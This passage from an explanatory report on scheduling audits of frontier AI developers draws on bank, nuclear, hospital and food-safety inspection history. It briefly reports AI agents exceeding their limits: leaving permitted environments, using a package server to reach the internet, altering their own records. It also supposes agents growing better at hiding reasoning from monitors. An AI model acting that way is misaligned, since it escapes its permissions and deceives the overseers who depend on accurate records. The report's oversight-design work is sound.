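KPMG replied, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Signature Bank, Silicon Valley audited by KPMG*, that its opinions rest on the evidence available up to their date and cannot reflect unexpected later events. This is a fair description of any audit, but a weak defence in this case, because interest rates had been rising for almost a year and the losses already existed.

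KPMG's better defence is that its task was to check the accounts, which can be accurate even when a company is in serious danger. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the US audit regulator, said in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* that a clean opinion doesn't necessarily mean a company is stable.

But auditors must also consider whether a company is likely to stay in business. In *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised how KPMG did this. They found that the audit plan KPMG presented to the bank's board in May 2022 didn't list rising interest rates as a risk. The day before it finished the audit, KPMG completed a checklist of warning signs and recorded none, although the staff identified at least six that the firm knew about. The staff took no position on whether KPMG had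 broken auditing standards, and KPMG noted that the banks' regulators had also considered them unlikely to fail.

The May 2022 plan closely resembles the January plan for an AI developer described earlier. Interest rates had only begun to rise that March, so giving them low priority was perhaps excusable in spring. It was no longer excusable by the following February, when KPMG also left the risk from rising rates out of its presentation of the finished audit to the bank's leaders. KPMG was already at the bank, so it needed only to revise the plan during the audit.

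### The run took two days

On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers discussed the news on social media and withdrew about $42 billion the next day. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. The two sums together were roughly 85 per cent of all deposits. For comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

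No inspection schedule could have dealt with this. Examiners visiting every week might have arrived on Monday 6 March and found the bank operating normally. Even daily visits would have left them only a few hours to respond.

Examiners could, however, have checked in advance how well the bank would cope. In 2022 it did not test whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked suitable arrangements for pledging collateral. It had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and responded partly by making their assumptions less demanding. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation probably wouldn't have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly.

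Auditors could take the same approach at an AI developer. The attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, and thieves might copy a model's weights in less time. An auditor can't plan to be present for such an incident, but can test beforehand whether staff can shut down a group of agents within an hour, at night, without the engineer who knows the procedure best. If the company misses that target in a drill, the auditor can report a current weakness, however likely a real incident is.

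Bank supervision differs from AI auditing in two relevant ways. The government could protect depositors after the bank failed, at a cost to the insurance fund that officials later estimated at $16.1 billion, but nobody can retrieve stolen model weights once they have spread. Bank supervisors also keep their ratings secret, partly because bad news about a bank can frighten depositors. After the discussions about a downgrade, officials left the bank's chief executive on the board of the San Francisco Fed because removing him might have signalled trouble. A bad audit of an AI developer wouldn't cause a run, so auditors could publish most findings quickly, as long as they left out details that would help an attacker.

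### Does it help to inspect more often?

The bank is a single case, and the Federal Reserve warns that the causes of one failure are hard to separate. Randomised experiments separate causes better because researchers can change one feature of inspection and keep the rest the same.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. They roughly doubled the rate of inspection over two years for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and they assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose the plants. The plants with more inspections complied with pollution limits only slightly better than the others.

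The researchers attribute the weak effect mainly to poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. At that ratio, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the total reduction by only a third.

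The result is a reason not to spend a larger audit budget on extra visits to AI developers without deciding what the auditors will look at. There are so few frontier developers that auditors can visit all of them, so they have to choose which systems and teams to examine within each company. They would gain more from spending extra days on a newly expanded agent system than on another general review.

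The officials' advantage may not carry over, though. They knew the local factories, and a plant with old equipment this year will probably still have it next year. An auditor's knowledge of an AI developer ages much faster. Random checks also have a use that the experiment did not measure, since they can correct low risk scores that would otherwise perpetuate themselves. (The same researchers' other experiment in Gujarat, on who pays auditors, concerns independence rather than frequency.)

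### Do surprise visits find more?

In the trial *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested how much advance notice matters. They invited every public hospital in Denmark, and 23 agreed to take part. Of these, 12 received unannounced visits and 11 received announced ones. Trained surveyors judged whether each hospital met 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety.

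The surveyors made 16,202 usable measurements. The failure rate they recorded was 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so a small benefit from surprise is still possible, but a large one is unlikely for hospitals like these. Surprise might have revealed more at the quarter or so of hospitals that declined to take part.

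Surprise inspections would probably matter more at an AI company than they did at hospitals in Denmark, at least for settings that leave no history. A hospital may find it hard to improve much in the weeks before a visit if the problem is how its departments work together, but a developer could switch on extra monitoring or restrict its agents' permissions on the morning of an audit and reverse both the next day. Where reliable logs exist, auditors can check past settings without arriving unannounced.

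Unannounced visits also do little to expose faults that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic believed that its contractor's test environments were offline, so it had nothing to hide from an auditor. Advance notice might have helped by prompting someone to check the connection. The strongest reason for unannounced visits is to catch deliberate concealment, which nuclear inspectors have to plan for and Danish hospital surveyors mostly do not.

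### When the timetable changes the findings

Schedules can also affect what inspectors write down. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections of restaurants, grocery shops, schools and other sites by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey.

Inspectors recorded about 3 per cent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and about 5 per cent fewer when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time. They were stricter after visiting a place with poor compliance, particularly one that had got worse. The study was observational, but it allowed for differences between inspectors and between establishments, so the decline over the day is unlikely to be due to dirtier kitchens being inspected earlier.

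These effects are small for any one visit. A restaurant that would be cited for 20 violations in the morning might be cited for 18 if it were the inspector's fourth visit of the day. The difference matters more when people use the records to compare companies or decide whom to inspect next, since a company's record may look clean partly because the inspector was tired.

An audit of an AI developer takes weeks, so the order of visits within a day hardly matters, but deadlines might. Auditors who have to finish before a model's launch have a reason not to start a new line of inquiry on the last afternoon, as a food inspector does at the end of a shift. The same few auditors also move between the same few companies, and having just seen excellent security at one developer or a disaster at another could influence how strictly they judge the next. Nobody has measured either effect in AI audits,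 and with so few audits, measuring them would take years.

### Scoring risk from past failures

Many regulators now use statistical models to decide where to send inspectors, which can work very well when there is enough past data. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. The paper estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to about twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces.

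The method depends on thousands of workplaces counting their injuries in much the same way every year. It also depends on dangers persisting, and a factory where many people were hurt last year is likely to be dangerous this year. With records from enough workplaces, a regulator can also test a model's predictions before relying on them.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of what can happen when these conditions don't hold. While the bank was in the regional group, the Federal Reserve used a scoring system called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk to suggest how many hours examiners should spend on each subject. For 2020, the suggested total was 3,920 hours, including 2,880 for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. Only 50 hours, about 1 per cent, were for liquidity risk, which later brought the bank down.

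An official told the Office of Inspector General that the system's developers had designed it for banks with assets below $10 billion and tested it only on such banks, using data from the 2008 financial crisis. There had been too few larger regional banks to test it on. It was therefore unsuitable for a much larger bank with an unusual group of customers and a different weakness.

Examiners were supposed to correct the scores with their own judgement, and to some extent they did. In 2020 they spent 6,872 hours on the bank, 75 per cent more than the system recommended. But they disagreed about how far they could depart from the recommended hours, which one person called "a detrimental handcuff". The standard measures of liquidity were also misleading, because they counted most of the bank's deposits as stable although a few large customers could withdraw them at any time.

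The Federal Reserve repeated the error when the pandemic began. It ranked banks by their exposure to businesses such as hotels and restaurants, classed Silicon Valley Bank as low risk, and cancelled five examinations of it. None of the five was specifically about liquidity or interest rates, so cancelling them may have done less harm than it seems. But the Fed based its ranking entirely on that spring's most visible danger, while the bank's deposits were growing at record speed.

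An AI auditor has far less history to draw on than the Federal Reserve had. There are only a handful of frontier developers, most of the known serious incidents date from 2026, and the models involved were new. Auditors guided by a score based on those incidents would check package servers and test environments, which are worth checking, but the score wouldn't help them find kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. A sensible plan would use past incidents to choose some of the tests and reserve a fixed share of the auditors' time for areas with low scores. If the Federal Reserve had reserved even 10 per cent of the 3,920 hours for a subject its system rated as safe, examiners could have spent 392 extra hours on liquidity in 2020, almost eight times the system's figure for that subject.

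## When should auditors come?

Auditors should probably visit a frontier developer every three months, and also after certain changes or incidents. Suppose a weakness starts small and doubles every four months. Auditors who come only in December can't find it before then, but if they split the same work into four quarterly visits, they have about a 94 per cent chance of finding it by June. Frequent visits don't help, though, if the auditors don't recognise what they see. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, government inspectors worked on site for years while acid ate a hole in the reactor's steel lid.

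### Four ways to choose the date

Auditors can come on fixed dates, before each model release, or when a trigger occurs, or they can stay at the company permanently. A trigger is an event or measured change that starts an audit or widens its scope, regardless of the schedule.

| Schedule | What starts the work | What auditors catch best | What they tend to miss | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
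| Fixed calendar | A date in the law or the contract | Lasting faults, gradual growth | Anything that begins and ends between visits | Tidy up beforehand; postpone risky changes until the auditors leave |
| Release-based | The company's plan to launch a model | Faults in the version customers will get | Internal deployment; models the company never releases | Call a new model an update; hand over the final version days before launch |
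| Trigger-based | A measured change or an incident | Sudden changes that somebody measures | Changes that nobody measures or reports | Stay just below the threshold; split one big change into several small ones |
| Continuous presence | Nothing, since the auditors are already there | Short-lived faults, early signs, staff's worries | Slow changes they have got used to | Steer them towards well-run teams; win them over; swamp them with documents |

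Developers tend to plan their own tests around releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published policies address when or how often the company evaluates its models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The developer usually picks the date for outside assessments too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in assessors when they expect the most meaningful test results. Waiting can be reasonable, because testers may learn little from a half-finished model. But choosing the date also allows a developer to avoid periods when assessors might see something embarrassing.

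### The calendar needs nobody's permission

The best argument for fixed dates is that auditors don't have to persuade anyone that something is wrong before they come. If a change has to trigger the audit, somebody has to notice the change, decide that it qualifies and tell the auditors, and that person usually works for the company. Anthropic didn't notice the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, so it couldn't have reported it. Auditors on a routine visit might have found the gap by testing the classifier.

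Auditors can also use routine visits to check the triggers. If the company reported three changes to its agents' permissions since the last visit and its records list seven, the auditors know they can't rely on its reports.

Audits at fixed intervals work badly for events whose evidence doesn't last long. The International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of detecting an event partly from how long the evidence lasts. If a developer deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, auditors who visit annually can see evidence of only about 8 per cent of brief incidents, and those who visit quarterly about a third. Requiring the developer to keep its logs for a year would solve this problem more cheaply than extra visits.

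Fixed dates are also predictable, but auditors can avoid that and still schedule audits by date. Operators of plants that make nuclear fuel send figures on their operations to the IAEA in near real time, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date to check them. The operator can't know in advance which figures the inspectors will check. An AI developer could likewise record its training runs and its agents' permissions every day in a file that it can't alter later, and auditors could choose which days' records to check.

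Fixed schedules can also be relaxed under pressure, though. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now inspects cybersecurity at power plants every three years instead of every two, and lists this among the changes that reduced its inspection effort. An interval set by law is harder to lengthen, but also harder to shorten when a risk starts growing faster.

### A release can be too late

There are good reasons to audit a model just before its release. Millions of people may start using it the next day, and the auditors can test the exact version those users will get. The company also has a strong reason to cooperate if it can't launch without the auditors' report.

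Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm before its release, and even if it never becomes part of a product. Someone can steal its weights as soon as they exist. An auditor who waited for a launch would never have examined the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

Even when the company releases the model, the audit may come late. Suppose staff start using a model internally in March and the company plans to launch it in September. If the auditors arrive in August, a risk that doubles every four months will already have grown 2.4-fold. A company could also keep its best model for internal use and release only weaker versions, which would make every audit look reassuring.

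Release-based audits become rushed when models follow each other quickly. Two Claude Opus models came out two and a half months apart, and at that pace auditors would have to complete almost five audits a year for a single series. They would probably check only what had changed since the last version. This is reasonable for one update, but after five updates nobody may have examined the whole system for a year.

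Auditors would do better to begin at the start of a large training run. At that point they can check who will have access to the weights and what the company plans to let the model do internally, although there is no finished model to test yet. They can test the model's abilities when training ends, and return before the launch to test the safeguards.

### One visit or four

Suppose a weakness appears in a developer's agent logs in month 1, affecting 1 per cent of records, and this share doubles every four months. In month m, the share is 0.01 × 2^((m − 1)/4). The auditors can read 300 records a year, which they draw at random from the month of their visit.

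If they read all 300 in month 12, they are almost certain to find the weakness, but by then it affects 6.7 per cent of records. If they read 75 in each of four visits, the chance that the first sample contains an affected record is

1 − (1 − 0.0141)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.66

The chance that the samples in months 3 and 6 are both clean is about 0.34 × 0.16, or 6 per cent.

| Month of visit | Records affected | Chance that this sample reveals the weakness | Chance that auditors have found it by now |
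|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 66% | 66% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 84% | 94% |
| 9 | 4.0% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 6.7% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

On average, the quarterly auditors find the weakness after 4.2 months, almost eight months sooner than with one yearly visit. Monthly visits with 25 records each would reduce the average only to 3.3 months, because each sample is so small.

Each visit also takes time to set up. If every extra visit takes as much work as reading 30 records, the quarterly auditors can read only 52 records each time. Their chance of finding the weakness by month 3 falls to 52 per cent, and their chance of finding it by month 6 falls to 86 per cent, which is still far better than waiting until December.

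If auditors often fail to recognise the weakness, splitting the work into quarterly audits makes them more likely to miss it all year. Suppose they recognise 17 per cent of affected records, the rate at which auditors in the sabotage experiment fully identified the planted faults. Quarterly auditors then have a 38 per cent chance of finding the weakness by month 6 and an 84 per cent chance by month 12. Auditors who read all 300 records in month 12 have a 97 per cent chance, because the weakness is more common by then.

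The example also assumes that the auditors immediately report what they find. If they take three months to write a report, their first warning reaches the company in month 6.

For OpenAI's package server, under the generous assumptions used earlier, auditor visits every 91 days would have raised the chance of a warning before the attack from 16 per cent to about two-thirds.

### How quickly could someone build a bomb?

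The IAEA checks that governments don't secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It decides how often to inspect based on how quickly a government could do this. For each material, the IAEA's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a government would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency uses this estimate to set a goal for how soon its inspectors should notice that a significant quantity (8 kilograms for plutonium) is missing.

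| Material | Conversion time | Inspectors should detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in other unused forms, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency assumes that the government already has all the necessary factories, has tested the process, and has the other parts of the bomb ready. An AI auditor could make similar worst-case assumptions, for example that an attacker who steals a model's weights already has the computers to run it.

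Even so, the one-month goal is three to four times the conversion time for metal. Transporting the material and assembling the bomb would take further time, but a government might still finish before the inspectors noticed. The goals are therefore a compromise between how fast a government could build a bomb and how often inspectors can visit. In practice, timeliness may get less weight than the goals suggest. The American think tank FDD (2017) says the agency puts more emphasis on establishing that no significant quantity has gone missing over a whole year.

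The IAEA also inspects more where the danger is greater. According to the 2022 edition of its glossary, routine inspections of a reactor may take up to 50 person-days a year. For larger sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is at least 450 person-days, and inspectors may stay continuously where operators handle large amounts of these materials. In countries where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can inspect some sites less.

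Auditors of AI developers could decide how often to check each risk by estimating how long it would take to get from the first weakness to serious harm. A board that gradually stops challenging its managers may take a year to cause trouble, so an annual review could be enough. Agents with too many permissions might cause harm within weeks or months. Thieves could copy a model's weights in days, which is too fast for any practical schedule of visits, so auditors would have to rely on drills like the one described earlier.

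However, the estimates would need frequent revision, because the time an AI agent needs to break into a system might halve within a year. The conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary because the physics and chemistry of plutonium haven't changed. Nuclear inspectors can also detect missing material by weighing what is left and comparing it with the records, but an AI developer still has its model's weights after someone has copied them.

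### Inspectors on site and a hole in the lid

The NRC uses several schedules at once to oversee American nuclear power plants. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC rates each indicator green (best), white, yellow or red (worst). Its baseline inspections cover what the indicators don't fully measure, and inspectors permanently based at each plant do much of this work. Other inspectors come when something goes wrong, and the agency sends a special team after a significant event. International standards that the NRC cites require both planned and reactive inspections, in proportion to the radiation risk.

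Nearly all of this failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In March 2002, its owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. Only a thin inner lining, never designed to withstand the pressure, held the water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

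The inspectors at the plant had seen signs of it. Until 1998, the reactor leaked no more than about 0.06 gallons of water a minute from unknown sources. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, roughly three or four times the rate before the rise. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon, so its inspectors didn't investigate the increase.

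FirstEnergy also had to clean acid deposits from its air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. It had seldom needed to clean them before, but it treated this as routine maintenance. An employee says that in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust and acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but said he wouldn't have considered them significant at the time.

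In 1993, the NRC and the industry considered severe corrosion of this kind unlikely because they expected someone to detect the leaks first, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. People at Davis-Besse did detect leakage but misunderstood the cause.

The indicators made matters worse, because Davis-Besse received only green ratings after the NRC introduced its colour system in April 2000. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its regional office was short of staff and sent people to plants with known problems instead. Under the new system, inspectors also left minor issues out of their reports, so the leakage no longer appeared there. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of the NRC's own task force, which concluded that the corrosion was preventable and that the agency had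 failed to use information it already had.

Inspections at another plant finally led to the discovery. In spring 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The NRC asked similar plants to look for cracks by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it shut the reactor down for refuelling on 31 March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant earlier, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. In a preliminary estimate in 2004, the NRC said the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from 16 February. At the lower end, FirstEnergy's preferred date would have left a margin of about two weeks.

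An evaluator embedded at an AI developer could easily make the resident inspectors' mistake. Someone who sees hundreds of alerts a week will get used to them, especially if friendly engineers have an innocent explanation for each. The NRC makes its resident inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another plant, partly to keep them objective. Embedded evaluators could swap companies in the same way, though developers might object to protect their trade secrets.

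Minor findings can also lead inspectors to major problems. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) quotes a speaker who called the Pilgrim nuclear plant "a textbook example" of this. Three white findings, the lowest level of concern above green, added up until the NRC had to look more closely at the plant, and its inspectors then found major problems. The leakage at Davis-Besse, by contrast, never counted as a finding.

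GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of deteriorating safety. The NRC disagreed, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO replied that the agency would only need to analyse data for changes. The data from Davis-Besse support GAO's position, because an alarm set at twice the usual leakage rate would have gone off in 1998.

### What should trigger an extra audit?

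At least five kinds of event could justify an extra audit of an AI developer. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Possible threshold | Why it might go off needlessly | Why it might not go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A model's time horizon is twice that of the last audited model | Estimates for one model are very uncertain | The tests have become too easy |
| Large training run | The company plans to use twice as much compute as in the largest audited run | The run fails | A little further training adds a dangerous ability |
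| New internal use | Agents get access to a new type of system | The access is harmless | Staff use the agents far more with the same permissions |
| Safeguard change | Staff remove, replace or loosen a safeguard | Staff make small adjustments every week | A safeguard fails and nobody notices |
| Incident | An agent leaves its permitted environment, at this company or another | The agent did nothing harmful | Nobody has discovered the incident yet |

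Auditors get the earliest warning from a planned training run, because they hear of it before the model exists. An incident comes later, but it can warn other companies early. The cracks at Oconee led to the discovery at Davis-Besse, just as the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to find its own break-ins. A serious incident at one developer should therefore trigger checks at all developers and any contractors they share.

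Some obvious thresholds would trigger audits too often. If use of agents kept growing as fast as it did for OpenAI's median researcher in October 2026, it would double every six weeks, and an audit at each doubling would mean eight audits a year. Agents get new types of access less often, and auditors can learn more from those changes about what could go wrong.

Companies could avoid a trigger by making changes in small steps. For example, five successive increases of 20 per cent multiply the compute for a training run by about 2.5, but none of them alone would set off a trigger that requires a doubling. Auditors should therefore compare a company's current state with its state at the last audit, not with its state a month ago.

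### False alarms and delay

A sensitive trigger brings the auditors sooner but also wastes more of their time. Suppose a developer records near-misses, such as attempts by agents to use forbidden tools, and averages ten a month. The monthly count varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Then the average begins to double every four months.

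| The alarm goes off at | False alarms while nothing has changed | Average delay once the growth begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 near-misses in a month | One a year | 2.4 months |
| 20 near-misses in a month | One in 24 years | 3.9 months |

With the higher threshold, the risk grows by about another 30 per cent before the auditors come. If a false alarm takes only a few days of the auditors' time, the lower threshold is probably worth it. But a company with five such triggers would have about five false alarms a year, and if each led to a full audit, someone would soon raise the thresholds.

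A short first check avoids much of this problem. Two auditors might spend a day finding out whether the increase is real and has a harmless explanation, and start a larger audit only if they aren't satisfied. They should write down each explanation so that auditors notice a suspicious pattern, such as five harmless explanations in a year.

Nuclear inspectors accept few false alarms. The IAEA usually sets the chance of one in its statistical tests at 5 per cent or less, because inspectors have to investigate each discrepancy. A false alarm in a nuclear inspection can also mean suspecting a government of building a bomb. For some checks, the IAEA accepts a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real loss of nuclear material. A false alarm at an AI company would take up some staff time and might anger the company, so AI auditors can use more sensitive tests and accept more false alarms.

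Counting near-misses can also discourage good monitoring, because a company that improves its monitoring will record more of them and set off the alarm. Auditors can correct for growth in the agents' workload by counting near-misses per thousand tasks, but to correct for better monitoring they also have to know what the company changed. Auditors should also call the company when near-misses fall suddenly, since a company that monitors less will record fewer.

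### A combined schedule and its costs

Brundage and colleagues recommend scheduling audits according to how fast the things being audited change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture in depth periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. They would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically if those conditions changed. For example, a conclusion about AI agents' permissions would lapse on the day the company gave the agents access to a new system.

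The invented audit plan at the start had 120 working days for one annual audit. The auditors could divide the same total like this:

| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Four quarterly visits of 20 days each | 80 |
| Reserve for triggers | 24 |
| Areas with low risk scores, some of them chosen at random | 16 |

At each quarterly visit, the auditors would score the risks again, compare the company's reported changes with its records, and read a sample of the latest logs. They would report within a month. At most four months would then pass between one visit and the next visit's report, so a risk that doubles every four months could double only once in that time. At one visit each year, the auditors would spend most of their time on governance.

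The reserve covers five false alarms at two days each and leaves 14 days for a real problem. That isn't enough for a serious investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, about 220 working days, which is almost twice the year's budget. The contract should therefore require the company to pay for more days after a serious incident, and the company should not be the one to decide whether an incident is serious enough. If any of the reserve is left in November, the auditors can use it on areas with low scores.

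The extra cost would be small for companies of this size. Even four separate audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic one would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. That is at most half a per cent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will require to have an audit. Qualified people are much scarcer than money, and the company's engineers would have to prepare for auditors four times a year instead of once.

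The auditors would also investigate less deeply. In 20 days they can repeat tests and check records, but they can't spend ten weeks on a difficult question, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report. They could continue working on one such question across visits, but they would lose time each quarter picking it up again.

Neither the Illinois Act nor the bill in Congress rules out this schedule, but Illinois requires only the yearly audit. A law that fixed the interval at three months could become outdated. If the doubling time fell to three months, auditors who need a month to report would have to come every two months to keep within one doubling. If it rose to eight months, they could come every seven months and spend more time on each visit.

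## What can cover the months between audits?

Between audits, readers depend mostly on information the developer produces about itself, such as internal audits, risk reports, incident reports and warnings from staff. Some of it arrives within days, but managers can delay or suppress nearly all of it. Outside auditors can make it more trustworthy by testing once a year whether the company's own checks work. This would still be needed with more frequent audits, since even the quarterly schedule described above would leave auditors away for about two-thirds of the working year.

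### Between the cut-off and the report

Financial auditors have a routine for "subsequent events", which are mainly events after the date of the accounts. *ISA (UK) 560 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), a standard from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, requires auditors to look for relevant events up to the date of their report, or as near to it as practicable. They ask managers what has happened, read the minutes of recent board meetings and the latest interim accounts, and find out how the company itself identifies such events. Managers also confirm in writing that the accounts reflect all of them. Auditors needn't repeat tests that gave satisfactory results, so the routine adds fairly little work.

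If an audit of an AI developer has a cut-off of 31 May and a report due in mid-July, the auditors could check in the second week of July for changes since the cut-off. They would ask about new models, new permissions and incidents, and read the minutes of the committee that approves releases.

However, managers can only report what they know. In early July 2026, the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' message board, so they could have said in good faith that nothing important had happened. Auditors who read the security team's alerts would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, because those alerts included the one from 27 June.

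Financial auditors have no duty to keep investigating after they date their report. But if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report had they known it at the time, they must raise it with the company. If the company won't correct the accounts or warn readers, the auditors must try to stop people relying on the report. Under the same rules, auditors who had given OpenAI a clean report on 1 July would have had to reopen it on learning that agents had been using the package server to reach the internet since 26 May. They would have had no duty to act on a weakness that first appeared on 10 July, because the report was correct when they wrote it. New weaknesses are the bigger worry at an AI developer, and the supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act would cover them for the largest companies.

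The FRC also lets auditors re-examine one corrected item and give it a later date than the rest of the report. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same when the developer replaces a single safeguard, so that readers can see which part of the report is newer.

### Extending an old test

A roll-forward extends the result of an earlier test to a later date. For example, financial auditors might test a control in September and then have to give an opinion on it as of 31 December. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for audit firms, lists some of the factors that determine how much more work they need to do. These include how serious the risk is, how much they tested the first time, and how many months remain.

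The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) requires auditors to find out whether a control has changed significantly since they tested it, and to decide what other evidence they need. For example, they can test records from the remaining months or how the company monitors the control.

Suppose auditors have read 299 randomly chosen agent logs up to 31 May and found no violations. They can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate was below about 1 per cent. To extend this finding to 31 August, they check every change to the agents' permissions and read another 60 logs from the summer. If those contain no violations either, the upper limit for the summer is about 5 per cent. The auditors should publish both figures, since the conclusion for the summer is much weaker.

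Roll-forwards suit controls that are fixed rules in software. If a program requires two approvals before anyone copies a model's weights, it will keep doing so until somebody changes the program or its settings, so the auditors mainly need to check that nobody has. That check isn't enough for a system that monitors agents' reasoning, because even if the system is the same in August as in May, the agents may be new and better at hiding what they do.

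The FRC recognises this problem in its rules for auditors who rely on tests from earlier years. These auditors must consider whether a control has become risky because it stayed the same while circumstances changed. They are allowed to test an unchanged control just once in every three audits, but must test it in every audit if they rely on it against a significant risk.

Roll-forwards are also a poor choice where someone may be cheating. The FRC notes that auditors who identify a risk of deliberate manipulation may decide they can't extend an earlier result, and may instead test at the end of the period or without notice. Auditors of an AI developer have to consider manipulation by models as well as managers, since some of the agents at OpenAI altered their own records.

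### A bridge letter, date by date

A bridge letter is a company's own statement about the months since its last SOC report. *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* (Foster-Key and Behl, of the accounting firm Grant Thornton) gives the example of a SOC 2 report that covers 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. A customer whose financial year ends in December also wants assurance for the last three months of 2025, so the company's managers sign a letter stating that the controls haven't changed significantly since the report. The auditor doesn't write, sign or check the letter.

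The following events are invented, but they fit those dates.

| Date | What happens | What the customer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The audited period ends | The auditor will report on the controls up to this day |
| 20 October 2025 | An engineer at an AI developer switches off the two-approval rule for copying weights, and forgets to switch it back on | Nothing |
| 10 December 2025 | A thief copies the weights using one stolen account | Nothing |
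| 31 December 2025 | Managers, who know of neither event, sign the bridge letter | The managers believe that the controls are unchanged |
| 30 September 2026 | The next audited period ends | Nothing new from the auditor |
| Mid-November 2026 | The auditor's next report describes the fault | The rule was off for months |

The managers didn't lie, and the auditor never promised anything about October to December. But the customer relied on a control that was off, and found out almost 13 months after the fault began.

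PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010), an older version of the American rules, ranks asking people questions as a weaker test of a control than watching staff work, reading documents or carrying out the control oneself. Under the standard, auditors can't conclude from answers alone that a control works, and a bridge letter is essentially a written answer.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose guidance covers SOC reports, sets no requirements for bridge letters, according to Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters*. Foster-Key and Behl report that financial auditors generally don't want to rely on a bridge letter for more than three months. Foster-Key and Behl advise against using one at all after significant changes to the controls, and suggest an interim report or an earlier audit instead. Bridge letters would therefore rarely suit an AI developer that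 replaces safeguards or widens its agents' access every few months.

Some companies issue bridge letters routinely. Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* says the company releases one at the end of every quarter and doesn't write special versions for individual customers. A fixed schedule helps customers notice a missing letter. An AI developer could improve on the usual letter by listing every change to its agents' permissions, with dates, so auditors could later check the list against the company's records.

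### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors check a company's controls on behalf of its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices an AI developer would face in creating such a team.

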